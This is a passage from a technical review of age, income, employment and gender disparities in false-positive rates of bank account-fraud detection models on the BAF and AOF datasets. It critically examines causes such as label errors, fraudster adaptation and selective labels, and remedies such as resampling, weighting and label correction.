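Pombal and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. Starting from equal fraud rates, they relabelled random honest applicants in group A as fraudsters until A's recorded fraud rate was double B's. About half of A's recorded frauds in the training data were then honest people, while the test labels stayed correct. The models flagged more of A's honest applicants, and the gap in FPRs was wider than when A really had twice B's fraud rate. The false labels made A look more fraudulent and also gave the models worse information about what fraud in A looks like.

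Label errors in the opposite direction reduced the disparity. The researchers gave A twice B's fraud rate, then relabelled random frauds in A as legitimate until the recorded rates matched. The resulting models tended to have the same FPR and recall in both groups. Some of the data repairs in a later section do the same thing deliberately.

Precision helps tell these causes apart. For LightGBM, the two groups had similar precision when only their fraud rates differed. Precision was clearly lower in group A when its fraud was harder to recognise or when some of its fraud labels were false.

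A bank can make the same comparison with the identity that Chouldechova derived, which splits the ratio of two FPRs into three factors. In the test month from the previous section, the FPR is 2.36 times as high for older applicants as for younger ones. That is the product of

- 2.02, the ratio of their odds of fraud,
- 1.39, the ratio of their recalls, and
- 0.84, the ratio of their wrongful flags per correct flag.

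The last factor is below 1, so flags are slightly more reliable for older people, and nothing here suggests poor separability or false accusations. A value well above 1 would be a reason to suspect either. However, the split is only arithmetic, and the first two factors can have a single cause, because a higher fraud rate can also raise a group's recall by leading the model to flag more of its members.

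### The five biased BAF variants

Jesus and colleagues built the same kinds of bias into the public BAF suite. All six datasets come from one generator. They sampled different numbers of applications by age and label to change group sizes and fraud rates, and added two artificial features to change separability.

| Dataset | Share over 50 | Fraud rate, 50 or under | Fraud rate, over 50 | Other difference |
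|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | – |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | – |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | – |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud is easier to recognise in the younger group |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, later 1.5% | 1.7%, later 1.5% | Fraud rates change after month six |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As Variant III, but only until month six |

The same 100 LightGBM configurations were trained on every dataset, so the FPR ratios on the other datasets can be compared with the ratio of about 0.3 on the base dataset.

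Many models were fairer on Variant I, where the fraud rates are equal, which suggests that unequal fraud rates cause part of the gap in the base dataset. But the ratios also varied more from model to model. Sampling noise cannot explain much of this variation, because the test months contain at least 19,000 older applicants. The configurations differed in how they treated older people, so a bank could gain a lot by comparing several.

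The FPR ratios on Variant II were about the same as on the base dataset, although the fraud rates differ much more between groups. The older group's fraud rate is almost five times as high as the younger group's in Variant II, compared with twice as high in the base dataset. The similar ratios are surprising because, in the normal model from earlier sections, the rule with the highest recall has an FPR ratio of 0.42 on the base dataset and 0.11 on Variant II.

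Honest older applicants fared better on Variant II, although the ratio does not show it. At a total FPR of 5 percent, a ratio of 0.3 means rates of 3.3 percent for younger applicants and 10.9 percent for older ones when older people are 23 percent of applicants, but 2.3 and 7.7 percent when they are half. The ratio did not fall, perhaps because the models relied on age less than the best rule would, or because much of the base gap comes from honest older applicants whose other details resemble those of fraudsters, which resampling would not change. Jesus and colleagues do not settle the question, and they used one dataset per variant, whereas the AOF experiments were repeated ten times.

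Recall rose on Variant III because the added features helped to identify fraud. The ratios of the groups' false-positive rates were comparable to those on the base dataset, so a gap of that size in false-positive rates can exist even when the groups have the same fraud rate.

The normal model shows why recall can be lower on Variant IV than on Variant II even if the fraud model works as well as before within each group. With Variant IV's training fraud rates, the best rule catches 61 percent of the fraud in older people's names and 21 percent of the fraud in younger people's. Total recall is 55 percent when 85 percent of frauds are in older people's names, but it drops to 41 percent when the groups have equal fraud rates.

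The loss was much larger on Variant V than on Variant III. The models had come to depend on two features that stopped being useful, and they became no fairer.

### Fraudsters and honest applicants react

Fraudsters who learn what a bank looks for can cause this kind of change. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* describes an experiment on the AOF data with two artificial groups of equal size and equal fraud rates. Two added features made fraud easy to recognise in one group during the training months. The researchers trained 50 LightGBM models and compared three situations: the features kept working in the test months, they stopped working because fraudsters had adapted, or they had never existed.

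When fraudsters adapted, the models' recall and fairness both fell, and the models did worse than if they had never had the features that made fraud easy to detect. They had relied on those features and failed to learn other useful patterns in the data. The models that looked best before the fraudsters adapted were neither the best nor the fairest afterwards. A bank that chooses a model by its past recall could therefore pick one that is especially vulnerable to adaptation.

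Honest applicants can change as well. *FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating the long-term effects of a model, gives the example of someone who is refused a loan and applies elsewhere. Each new application triggers a credit check, which lowers the person's credit score and makes the next refusal more likely. BAF's inputs also include a credit risk score, so a wrongful refusal by one bank could make an honest applicant look more suspicious to another.

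### Refused applicants and the rising false-positive rate

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused were honest, but *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* reports that banks commonly count them all as frauds when training the next model.

The researchers simulated this over four rounds. In the first round, they trained on three months of data, set the threshold on the fourth month and tested on the fifth. In each later round, they moved forward a month and added the old validation month to the training data. After the first round, the recorded frauds were the ones earlier models had missed, which eventually come to light, plus everyone those models had flagged. Because AOF contains the true labels, the researchers could compare the FPR the bank would have believed it had with the real one.

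The bank would have seen 5 percent in every round. The real FPR for older applicants rose from 8 to 30 percent, and that for younger applicants reached 15 percent. (The paper prints 15 percent as the younger group's starting value too, but it also says that the rates tripled, so the true starting value was probably about 5 percent.)

The threshold causes much of this increase. Suppose each new model ranks honest applicants exactly as the last one did. The first model flags 5 percent of them, and the bank records these people as frauds. When the bank sets the next threshold, it flags 5 percent of the remaining 95 percent as well as everyone it flagged before, so the real FPR rises to 9.75 percent. By the fourth round it is 18.5 percent. The experiment came close to this if older people were 20 percent of honest applicants, since final rates of 30 percent for them and 15 percent for everyone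 else average 18 percent.

Leaving refused applicants out of the data would not fix the threshold, because the bank would still set it to flag 5 percent of the honest applicants it had accepted. But the bank can detect the problem without labels, since the share of applications it flags rises after each retraining.

Giving each age group its own threshold did not solve the problem either. The researchers set the thresholds to equalise the groups' FPRs on the mislabelled validation month, but the real FPRs still tended to diverge. Discarding the oldest training months, as many companies do to save storage and computing, brought the real FPR closer to the believed one but widened the gap between groups.

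### Measuring and retraining without the missing labels

A bank cannot check fairness using accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a zero gap among accepted applicants does not guarantee a zero gap overall. For equal opportunity in lending, the measured gap among accepted applicants is always zero. For predictive equality in fraud screening, it is also always zero, because the model flagged none of the accepted applicants and their false-positive rate is therefore zero in every group.

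Predicting the missing labels adds another error. In each group, the estimated fraud rate is off by the refusal rate times the average prediction error among refused applicants. In the test month from the previous section, the model flags 4.2 percent of younger applications and 9.9 percent of older ones. If the bank overestimated the share of fraud among refused applicants by ten percentage points in both groups, the younger group's fraud rate would appear as 1.3 percent instead of 0.9, and the older group's as 2.8 percent instead of 1.8. A model trained on these labels would then learn an exaggerated difference between the groups.

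*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that measures of accuracy and fairness can still be narrowed to a range of possible values when some labels are missing. In the same test month, the older group's FPR could be anywhere from zero, if every refused applicant was a fraudster, to 10.0 percent, if all were honest. The younger group's could be between zero and 4.2 percent. If at least 80 percent of refused applicants in each group are honest, the ranges shrink to 8.2–10.0 percent for older people and 3.4–4.2 percent for younger ones. These ranges don't overlap, so a bank that is confident in the 80 percent figure can be sure the gap exists without knowing any refused applicant's true outcome.

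Retraining only on accepted applicants can also strengthen a model's unwarranted preference for one type of borrower. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which 90 percent of applicants are one type, 10 percent are another, and all of them would repay. If the lender's first model accepts only the rarer type, the lender sees every accepted applicant repay. Retraining on these results pushes the model's preference for that type to the highest value allowed, although the best model given every applicant's outcome would have no preference. The lender never learns that the 90 percent it rejects would also repay.

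The remedy proposed by Valdrighi and colleagues assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. The outcomes of accepted applicants give a range of plausible probabilities for each refused one, and the lender trains its model against the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method came closer than its rivals to a model trained with every label. It requires knowing how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar people, which the lender cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this from a small set of applicants accepted at random. They did not test the method on fraud, where the assumption is weaker because fraudsters imitate honest applicants.

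### From pattern to cause

Because several causes can be present at once, the table is a guide to what a bank should check first.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The gap changes direction from one sample or training run to another | One group is too small | Compare the gap with those between random groups of the same sizes |
| One group has a higher FPR but less missed fraud, and precision is similar in both | Fraud is more common in that group | Equalise fraud rates in the training data and see whether the gap shrinks |
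| One group has more missed fraud and lower precision, often with a higher FPR | Fraud is harder to recognise in that group | Compare the groups' recall at the same FPR, and see whether hiding the group widens the gap |
| One group has a higher FPR and lower precision, and many of its recorded frauds were never confirmed | Honest people have been labelled as fraudsters | Reinvestigate a sample of the group's recorded frauds |
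| The gap is small in the validation month but wide later | The applicants or their features have changed | Compare each group's features and scores month by month |
| Recall drops in one group, and a once-useful feature no longer predicts fraud | Fraudsters have adapted | Retrain without the feature and compare recall on recent months |
| The validation FPR stays at 5 percent, but the bank flags more applications after each retraining | Refused applicants are missing from the data or count as frauds | Accept a small random sample of flagged applicants and wait for their outcomes |

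## Trade-offs across age, income, employment status and gender

A model can be close to parity on one attribute and far from it on another at the same threshold, because grouping the same wrongly flagged applicants by a different attribute gives different false-positive rates (FPRs). Closing the gap on one attribute can also open a gap on another. A bank that has found the cause of its age gap therefore still doesn't know how its model treats people with low incomes or without steady jobs.

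Suppose older applicants tend to have higher incomes, and the model has an overall false-positive rate (FPR) of 5 percent. The bank then sets a separate threshold for each age group so that both groups have an FPR of 5 percent. The last column assumes that, within each age group, the FPRs for both income groups change by the same factor.

| Honest applicants | Share | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
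| Younger, lower income | 45% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Younger, higher income | 32% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Older, lower income | 5% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Older, higher income | 18% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| **FPR ratio by age** | | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| **FPR ratio by income** | | 0.87 | 0.54 |

With the original thresholds, the model meets the usual 0.8 fairness benchmark across income groups but falls far short of it across age groups. The new thresholds shift wrongful refusals from older people to younger people, most of whom have lower incomes, so the model then fails the benchmark across income groups.

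### Results on the BAF data

The false-positive rates of LightGBM models trained on BAF can differ more by employment status than by age. Nasif and colleagues report ratios between groups' rates of 0.12 to 0.77 by age, 0.39 to 0.52 by income and 0.11 to 0.18 by employment status. Even a model with the best age ratio would therefore have flagged honest people in one employment group more than five times as often as in the other.

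Nasif and colleagues credit these results to a 2025 paper by Bernardete Ribeiro and colleagues, *Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks targeting learning and inference in highly imbalanced datasets*, but don't explain what varies within each range. Each range may cover the six BAF datasets. The variants are designed to change the age groups but not the income or employment groups, which would explain why only the age ratio varies so much. Nasif and colleagues' tables contain errors, so the 2025 paper is a safer source for exact values.

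The cited recall for LightGBM is 45 percent at a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent, so these models would probably catch about half of the fraud if that rate were 5 percent.

Ribeiro is part of a University of Coimbra group that tests spiking neural networks on BAF, partly because they need little power on specialised chips. *Exploring Neural Joint Activity in Spiking Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (Perdigão, Antunes and colleagues, 2024) used several output units per class instead of one.

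| Dataset | Recall at 5% FPR | FPR ratio by age |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.8% | 0.98 |
| Variant I | 40.7% | 0.97 |
| Variant II | 47.1% | 0.99 |
| Variant III | 41.8% | 0.98 |
| Variant IV | 35.5% | 0.99 |
| Variant V | 35.0% | 0.99 |

For income and employment status, the abstract says only that the ratios are above 0.90. It also gives the average recall as 47.08 percent, but the average over the six datasets is 40.5 percent. The project's code (listed on Ecosyste.ms as *neural-joint-activity-in-snns*) repeats the classification several times on each dataset, so 47.08 percent may be the average of repeated runs on Variant II.

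The age ratios are about as close to 1 as test months of this size can show, since chance would give an average ratio of 0.97 or 0.98 even if both groups had the same true FPR. Ratios this close to 1 are surprising on Variant II, where the age groups have very different fraud rates. The benchmark listing for the study gives recall and fairness as separate entries, so the two columns may not describe the same trained networks.

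LightGBM's recall on the base dataset is 51.8 percent in the same listing, nine points above the spiking network's. In the normal model from earlier sections, equalising FPRs across age groups lowers recall by only 1.3 points, so most of the difference is probably because the network is worse at detecting fraud.

Nasif and colleagues report that SpikeConv, the best network in their 2025 paper, caught 56.9 percent of the fraud at an FPR of about 5 percent. Its reported accuracy of 94.8 percent is within half a percentage point of what its recall and FPR imply. The disputed 90.8 percent result fails this check. The paper does not give SpikeConv's FPR ratios for any attribute, so its higher recall is not evidence that a bank can have both high recall and similar FPRs across groups.

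Their own networks' ratios were lowest by employment status in all five configurations with usable figures. One configuration had ratios of 0.99 by income, 0.97 by age and 0.90 by employment status. The problems with their results make the exact values doubtful, but these ratios are another reason not to treat parity by age as evidence of parity by other attributes.

The Coimbra group has since described a search that tunes spiking networks for both recall at 5 percent FPR and fairness across attributes such as age, income and employment status. The description appears in the 2025 *Book of Extended Abstracts* of IbPRIA, an Iberian conference on pattern recognition, and includes no results.

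### Where to divide the groups

Nasif and colleagues split applicants at age 50, at 0.5 on BAF's income scale, and between employment codes 2 and 3, calling the employment groups "stable" and "unstable". But employment status is a category, so that split makes sense only if the codes happen to be ordered from secure to insecure work.

The choice matters even for an attribute with a natural order, such as income. Suppose a model wrongly flags 9 percent of honest applicants in the lowest fifth of incomes, 3 percent in the middle three fifths and 7 percent in the highest fifth. Its overall false-positive rate is 5 percent.

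| Division between lower and higher incomes | FPR, lower | FPR, higher | FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.85 |
| Above the lowest fifth | 9.0% | 4.0% | 0.44 |
| Below the highest fifth | 4.5% | 7.0% | 0.64 |

The model passes the 0.8 benchmark only if the bank divides applicants at the median income, because each half then combines people the model often flags with people it rarely flags. A bank should check the false-positive rate in each income band before combining bands, and should not choose its groups based on the ratio they produce.

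If the false-positive rate rises steadily with age, a higher age cutoff between the younger and older groups usually makes the gap between them look wider. It also leaves fewer people in the older group, so the estimate is less precise.

### When the attribute is evidence of fraud

Equal-treatment rules often cover age and sex but less often income or employment status, which banks also have ordinary business reasons to use, such as setting a credit limit. Nasif and colleagues list income among the main indicators of fraud on BAF, based on how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in each input.

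Age is informative too, but a fraudster has less control over it. Someone using a stolen identity usually has to give the victim's real date of birth but can invent an income and a job. The income on a fraudulent application may therefore be what the fraudster thinks will get a large credit line, not what the victim earns. This weakens the case for equal recall by income, because missed fraud at a given stated income does not necessarily harm people who earn that amount. Fraudsters could also exploit a rule that is more lenient towards certain incomes by claiming those incomes.

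The case for equal FPRs is less affected, since an honest applicant on a low income who is wrongly flagged loses access to an account whether or not low income is good evidence of fraud. But equalising FPRs lowers recall more when the attribute is more informative. In the normal model, if two groups of equal size have fraud rates of 0.4 and 1.9 percent, the best rule at a 5 percent limit catches 53.9 percent of the fraud. Equal FPRs reduce this to 48.2 percent, a loss of 5.7 points, which is more than four times the loss from equal FPRs by age on the base dataset. A bank may reasonably decide not to close the gap in FPRs completely, but it should still measure it.

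### Gender in card payments

Most of the evidence on gender comes from card payments. The 2024 audit by Kamalaruban and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Featurespace, used two synthetic datasets. Sparkov covers 1,000 cardholders over two years, and IBMCard covers 2,000 cardholders over several decades. The audit averaged results over ten training runs.

A single threshold for everyone allowed five false positives for each fraud caught. This "FP ratio" of 5 means a precision of 16.7 percent, not a false-positive rate of 5 percent. In the opening example of 100,000 applications, a model that caught 500 frauds at this ratio would wrongly flag 2,500 people, a false-positive rate of about 2.5 percent.

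As well as recall, the audit measured the value detection rate, which is the share of the money in fraudulent payments that the model catches. If a model catches eight frauds of €50 and misses two of €2,000, its recall is 80 percent but its value detection rate is 9 percent. Two groups with equal recall can therefore have very different protection against large losses. A bank screening account applications could calculate a similar measure by weighting each fraud by the proposed credit limit.

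Kamalaruban and colleagues also divided each gap between men and women by the larger of the two rates. For FPRs, this relative gap equals 1 minus the FPR ratio. They called a relative gap significant if it exceeded 0.05, which is a threshold for size, not a statistical test. For FPRs, that threshold corresponds to a ratio of 0.95, much stricter than the usual 0.8.

With the shared threshold, neither dataset had a significant gap in recall or value detection rate. The gaps in precision and false-positive rate were significant only after the researchers divided them by the larger rate. False positives were so rare that the differences in percentage points looked negligible.

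When each gender had its own threshold, set to give the same FP ratio, gaps in recall and value detection rate became significant on IBMCard at a ratio of 5, and they were significant on both datasets at some stricter ratios. An equal FP ratio means equal precision, and requiring it can widen a gap in recall, as in the earlier example where fraud was harder to recognise in one group.

Because both datasets are synthetic, the audit is better evidence of how the measures behave than of how banks treat women and men. Kamalaruban and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their main findings held on both datasets.

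They also recommend measuring fairness for each cardholder over time, such as over the last 100 payments. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent per payment gives an honest cardholder an 18 percent chance of at least one wrongful flag in 100 payments, and a rate of 0.3 percent gives a 26 percent chance. An average false-positive rate also does not reflect that wrongly declining a payment for essential goods does more harm than declining one for a luxury.

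### Unequal subgroups behind equal averages

A model can pass the ratio test by age and by income while treating one combination of the two much worse. Here is an example with 100,000 honest applicants.

| Honest applicants | Number | Wrongly flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, lower income | 38,500 | 1,771 | 4.6% |
| Younger, higher income | 38,500 | 1,925 | 5.0% |
| Older, lower income | 11,500 | 920 | 8.0% |
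| Older, higher income | 11,500 | 391 | 3.4% |

The false-positive rate is 4.8 percent for younger people and 5.7 percent for older people, a ratio of 0.84. It is 5.4 percent for people on lower incomes and 4.6 percent for those on higher incomes, a ratio of 0.86. Both ratios are above the 0.8 benchmark, but older people on lower incomes have a false-positive rate of 8.0 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for everyone else, a ratio of 0.58.

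A model can have equal false-positive rates across age groups and across income groups but unequal rates for combinations of the two. If the four combinations of age and income were equal in size, the rate could be exactly 5 percent for older, younger, lower-income and higher-income people while the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of older people on lower incomes and no older people on higher incomes.

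If every combination of attributes is tested, some subgroups will look badly treated by chance. If 20 subgroups each had 1,000 honest applicants and a true false-positive rate of 5 percent, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 3.7 percent and the highest about 6.3 percent. Their ratio would be about 0.6, even though the model treated all the subgroups equally.

### The 2022 method for several attributes

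M Y, Ravindran and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Attribute Fairness*, proposed a way to reduce gaps across several attributes without retraining the model. They worked at Adobe and wanted to even out error rates across countries and currencies in online payments. When the aim is similar FPRs, the method works as follows:

1. List possible thresholds, such as 0.60, 0.61 and so on up to 0.90, and compute each group's FPR at every threshold.
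2. Discard any threshold that gives a group an FPR more than two standard deviations above the average across groups.
3. For each group, choose the remaining threshold with the highest F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight.
4. Check that every group's FPR is within two standard deviations of the new average. If not, repeat steps 2 and 3.

The strong version applies this test to every combination of attributes, such as Americans who pay in rupees. The weak version tests each attribute separately. With 100 countries and 100 currencies, the strong version could cover 10,000 groups, compared with 200 for the weak version. M Y and colleagues recommend the strong version for up to ten attributes. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they drop attributes that largely duplicate others and ignore combinations with fewer than 100 transactions.

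On Adobe's private payment data, separate thresholds for each country considerably reduced the differences in false positives and missed fraud. In another test, adjusting for currency also reduced the differences between countries, because currency and country are closely related. In the example that opened this section, however, closing the age gap widened the income gap.

The two-standard-deviation test suits attributes with many values, but five or fewer groups can never fail it, and that includes the four age and income subgroups above. With two groups, for example, each rate is exactly one standard deviation from their average, so FPRs of 1 and 50 percent would pass. A bank comparing so few groups would need to replace this test with a limit on the FPR ratio or difference.

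The minimum of 100 transactions is also too low for fraud screening. In a subgroup of that size, an estimated FPR of 5 percent would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the subgroup's fraud rate were 1.1 percent, it would contain about one fraud, so its recall would be almost impossible to estimate. The procedure has no cap on the total FPR, so a bank would have to add its 5 percent limit to the search.

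## Changing the training data

Once a bank knows why its model treats groups differently, it can try to fix the data before training a new model. It can resample applications to equalise the groups' fraud rates, weight some applications more heavily, or correct labels that look wrong. Resampling and weighting can narrow the age gap with a small loss of recall. Correcting labels is riskier because the labels that look most wrong often belong to well-disguised frauds.

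### Equalising fraud rates by resampling

In prevalence sampling, the bank discards legitimate applications from the group with the lower fraud rate until the two rates match. Per 100,000 applications, the base BAF dataset has 693 frauds among 77,000 younger applicants and 414 among 23,000 older ones. To raise the younger group's fraud rate from 0.9 to 1.8 percent, the bank would discard about 38,500 legitimate applications, half of all applications from that group. It would still set the threshold and measure error rates on data with the original mix.

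Random discarding changes the group's overall odds of fraud in the earlier odds formula, but not f(x) ÷ g(x), the evidence from an application's details. A model trained on the remaining data no longer learns that applications in older people's names are more often fraudulent. If fraud is equally easy to recognise in both groups, a single threshold then gives both the same false-positive rate (FPR). In the normal model, this lowers recall by 1.3 points, as does any other way of equalising FPRs.

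Resampling cannot help when the groups differ only in how recognisable fraud is, as Jesus and colleagues note of BAF's Variant III. In the earlier example with mismatched email addresses, the bank would discard nobody and the FPR ratio would stay at 0.62. Even when resampling equalises the recorded fraud rates, the model still learns from honest people recorded as fraudsters.

### Searching for the best balance

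In 2025, Yalcin and colleagues published a method for finding the best mix of groups and labels in data with few frauds and few older applicants. It has three settings, each running from 0 (no change) to 1 (full balance). The first moves the older group's share of the data towards half, the second moves the share of frauds towards half, and the third brings the groups' fraud rates together. The team tried values 0.1 apart, then searched in steps of 0.01 around the best five combinations.

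They did not measure recall at 5% FPR, because the search also chose the threshold. They measured fairness, in the sense of demographic parity, as the share of older applicants flagged divided by the share of younger applicants flagged. They measured performance as the correlation between predicted and true labels. The table shows results from the finer search, first on the small sample that guided the search and then on a tenth of BAF.

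| Classifier | Flag ratio, small sample | Flag ratio, larger test | Recall, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.51 | 19% |
| Naive Bayes | 1.01 | 0.55 | 1% |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 | 22% |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.93 | 0.78 | 48% |

The small sample of 1,000 rows would contain only about 43 older applicants and 11 frauds. With so few cases and so many combinations to try, the search could find a ratio near 1 by chance. On the larger test, four of the five classifiers flagged older applicants little more than half as often as younger ones, even though the older group's fraud rate in this study was about 3.5 times as high. Yalcin and colleagues call the deterioration acceptable, but all five ratios are outside their acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.2.

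One support vector machine from the coarser search had a precision of 9 percent and a recall of 48 percent, which imply an FPR of about 5.4 percent, close to the bank's limit. Its flag ratio was 0.54. Only naive Bayes reached the acceptable range on the larger test, with a ratio of 0.88 in the coarser search, but its accuracy of 27 percent means that it wrongly flagged about three quarters of honest applicants.

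At a fixed false-positive limit, two of the three settings should make little difference. Increasing the share of frauds equally in both groups multiplies every application's odds of fraud by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. Adding older applicants without changing their fraud rate leaves the odds within each group unchanged. In the study's first experiments, most classifiers flagged nobody until frauds made up half of the training data, but a lower threshold would probably have fixed this too.

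The study also reports precision of 76 to 82 percent for standard classifiers trained on data balanced this way. The test data were probably balanced too, because those figures cannot come from a test set with 1.1 percent fraud. At that fraud rate, the logistic regression's recall of 76 percent and precision of 77 percent would imply accuracy above 99 percent, but its reported accuracy is 76 percent.

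### Weighting applications by their value

Instead of treating all applications in a group alike, *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) estimates how useful each one is for training:

1. Train one model to predict fraud and another to predict the applicant's age group.
2. Compute the entropy of each prediction, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50 percent. (The paper's formula omits the minus signs.)
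3. Calculate the application's utility as α × fraud entropy + (1 − α) × age entropy, where α is between 0 and 1.
4. Use the utilities as training weights, or equalise the fraud rates by discarding the least useful legitimate applications first.

Suppose α is 0.5. An application with a 20 percent predicted chance of fraud and a 50 percent chance of coming from an older person has a utility of 0.86. One with a 1 percent chance of fraud and a 95 percent chance of coming from an older person has a utility of 0.18. The second has a lower utility because it adds little new information about fraud and its details strongly reveal age.

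The researchers tested both uses on the bank's private AOF data. They measured recall at 5% FPR and compared FPRs, false-negative rates and the share of applications flagged across age groups. For comparison, they trained models on unchanged data, on randomly resampled data, and on data weighted with Kamiran and Calders's 2012 method, which weights applications by group and label so that the groups' fraud rates match. On the base BAF dataset, this method would count each fraudulent application from the younger group as about 1.2 cases and each one from the older group as about 0.6.

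Fairness improved by up to 40 percentage points while recall fell by less than one point. Some of the best models caught about 77 percent of the fraud with a fairness ratio above 0.85. Weighting generally did better than discarding, probably because it kept all the data. These results are plausible because reaching an FPR ratio of 0.8 lowered the normal model's recall by only 0.8 points.

The comparison with the older methods is less convincing. The listed settings give 198 versions of the training data, each used to train 25 models, so the new methods had 4,950 chances to produce a good result, while the three alternatives had 75 in total. All the results come from the test months, which probably contained about 1,250 frauds, so the standard error of recall was about 1.2 points. The reported gain of up to one point of recall over the best model trained on unchanged data could easily come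 from selecting a model that scored well by chance.

The value of α affects which cause the method addresses. With α near 1, the bank discards the younger applications that look most honest. These applications score far below the threshold, so the model's estimates near the threshold hardly change and the age gap may remain. This fits the finding that the fairest models tended to have a low α.

The researchers say their methods address all sources of bias in the data, but they did not test the sources separately. Weighting cannot help a model recognise fraud if the features carry no information about it. Wrong labels are another weakness, because the method gives extra weight to applications with uncertain predictions, and some of these may be mislabelled.

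### Correcting suspect labels

Label correction is meant for false accusations and overlooked fraud. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024), in *Fair-OBNC*, adapted an existing method called ordering-based noise correction (OBNC). Their version works as follows:

1. Train a set of classifiers on the recorded labels, without using age.
2. Find the labels that most classifiers contradict, and rank them by the strength of the disagreement. If 90 of 100 classifiers call a recorded fraud legitimate, the margin is (2 × 10 − 100) ÷ 100 = −0.8.
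3. Choose how far each group's fraud rate may differ from the overall rate.
4. Go down the ranking and flip a label only if that brings its group's fraud rate closer to the overall rate. Stop when the rates are close enough, when the number of flips reaches a cap, or when the disagreement becomes too weak.

On 100,000 applications from the base BAF dataset, a tolerance of 5 percent would require relabelling about 147 older frauds as legitimate and 117 legitimate younger applications as fraudulent. (Anyone implementing the method should check the signs. As printed, the formula and algorithm together would add fraud labels to the group that already has too many.)

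The experiments used BAF's Variant II. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues shuffled the age column to remove any real connection between age and fraud, then flipped 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels in one group, A. The table compares the training labels with the true ones when 20 percent of both the fraud and the legitimate labels in that group were flipped. The uncorrected figures follow from the design, and the others are averages over 50 random settings. "Massaging" is an older method that uses a single model to choose which labels to flip.

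| Training labels | Uncorrected | Fair-OBNC | Massaging | OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 90.0% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 81.2% |
| Honest people in A recorded as fraudsters | 20.0% | 11.3% | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| Honest people in B recorded as fraudsters | 0% | 3.7% | 10.0% | 19.1% |
| Frauds in A recorded as legitimate | 20.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 89.0% |

Fair-OBNC corrected almost half of the legitimate cases wrongly labelled as fraud in group A, but it introduced the same error in group B, whose labels had all been correct. It also doubled the share of group A's frauds labelled as legitimate. Plain OBNC left about nine in ten frauds in both groups labelled as legitimate. When fraud is rare, classifiers predict "legitimate" for most cases labelled as fraud, so a method that changes labels to match those predictions will mislabel many real frauds.

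Oliveira e Silva and colleagues flagged the 1 percent of applications with the highest scores and measured demographic parity, so they did not report recall at a 5 percent false-positive rate. Compared with training on the noisy labels, Fair-OBNC increased the parity ratio by 150 percent on average, with slightly lower recall. Prevalence sampling did about as well overall, is simpler, and does not invent labels. Massaging reduced the parity ratio to zero because the model gave its highest scores to the group that had received the new fraud labels. The study includes no significance tests.

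*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) had already found that OBNC recovered the original labels better than the other correction methods, but that its models did about as well as models trained on uncorrected data when the test labels were noisy too. The study measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the difference between the groups' FPRs.

*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) also uses information about similar applications to choose which labels to flip. It links each application to its ten nearest neighbours, then strengthens links within tight clusters and weakens links between clusters. An application gets a higher correction score if its label differs from those of closely linked neighbours (weight 0.6), if the classifier is uncertain about it (0.2), or if flipping its label would improve demographic parity (0.2). The number of flips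 is calculated as in Fair-OBNC.

The fairness term probably has little influence on which labels the method flips. With thousands of recorded frauds, flipping one label changes the parity ratio by far less than 0.001, and the paper describes no rescaling. The neighbour term has the same weakness as OBNC, because a real fraud surrounded by honest applications has a different label from nearly all its neighbours.

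Sulaiman and Roy tested GFLC on the same noisy version of Variant II, with errors in both kinds of label. Its AUC was 0.874 at 5 percent noise and 0.799 at 20 percent, compared with 0.813 and 0.752 for Fair-OBNC. They varied the threshold instead of fixing the FPR at 5 percent. At 5 percent noise, one threshold gave GFLC recall of about 45 percent with an FPR near 5 percent, and Fair-OBNC recall of about 50 percent with an FPR of about 10 percent. GFLC's demographic parity ratio stayed near 1 at every threshold.

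The comparison favours GFLC, because its results come from one chosen configuration and Fair-OBNC's are averages over 50 random ones. Sulaiman and Roy also did not compare GFLC with prevalence sampling. A bank could compare Fair-OBNC with prevalence sampling on BAF using the open-source toolkit that Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aequitas Flow*, where Fair-OBNC is called LabelFlipping.

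Demographic parity was a reasonable target in these experiments because shuffling age had made the true fraud rates equal. Fraud rates in the base dataset are unequal, so demographic parity does not guarantee equal FPRs there, especially at strict limits. In the normal model, the FPR ratio falls from 0.92 at the 5 percent limit to 0.82 when the bank flags only 1 percent of applications, and younger applicants have the higher FPR.

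### What flipping labels does to recall

If a bank with the base dataset's recorded fraud rates relabelled frauds in the older group as legitimate until the groups' rates matched, it would change 207 of that group's 414 fraud labels per 100,000 applications. Pombal and colleagues did this to artificial groups without changing the test labels, but a bank that corrected all its records would also measure recall on the new labels.

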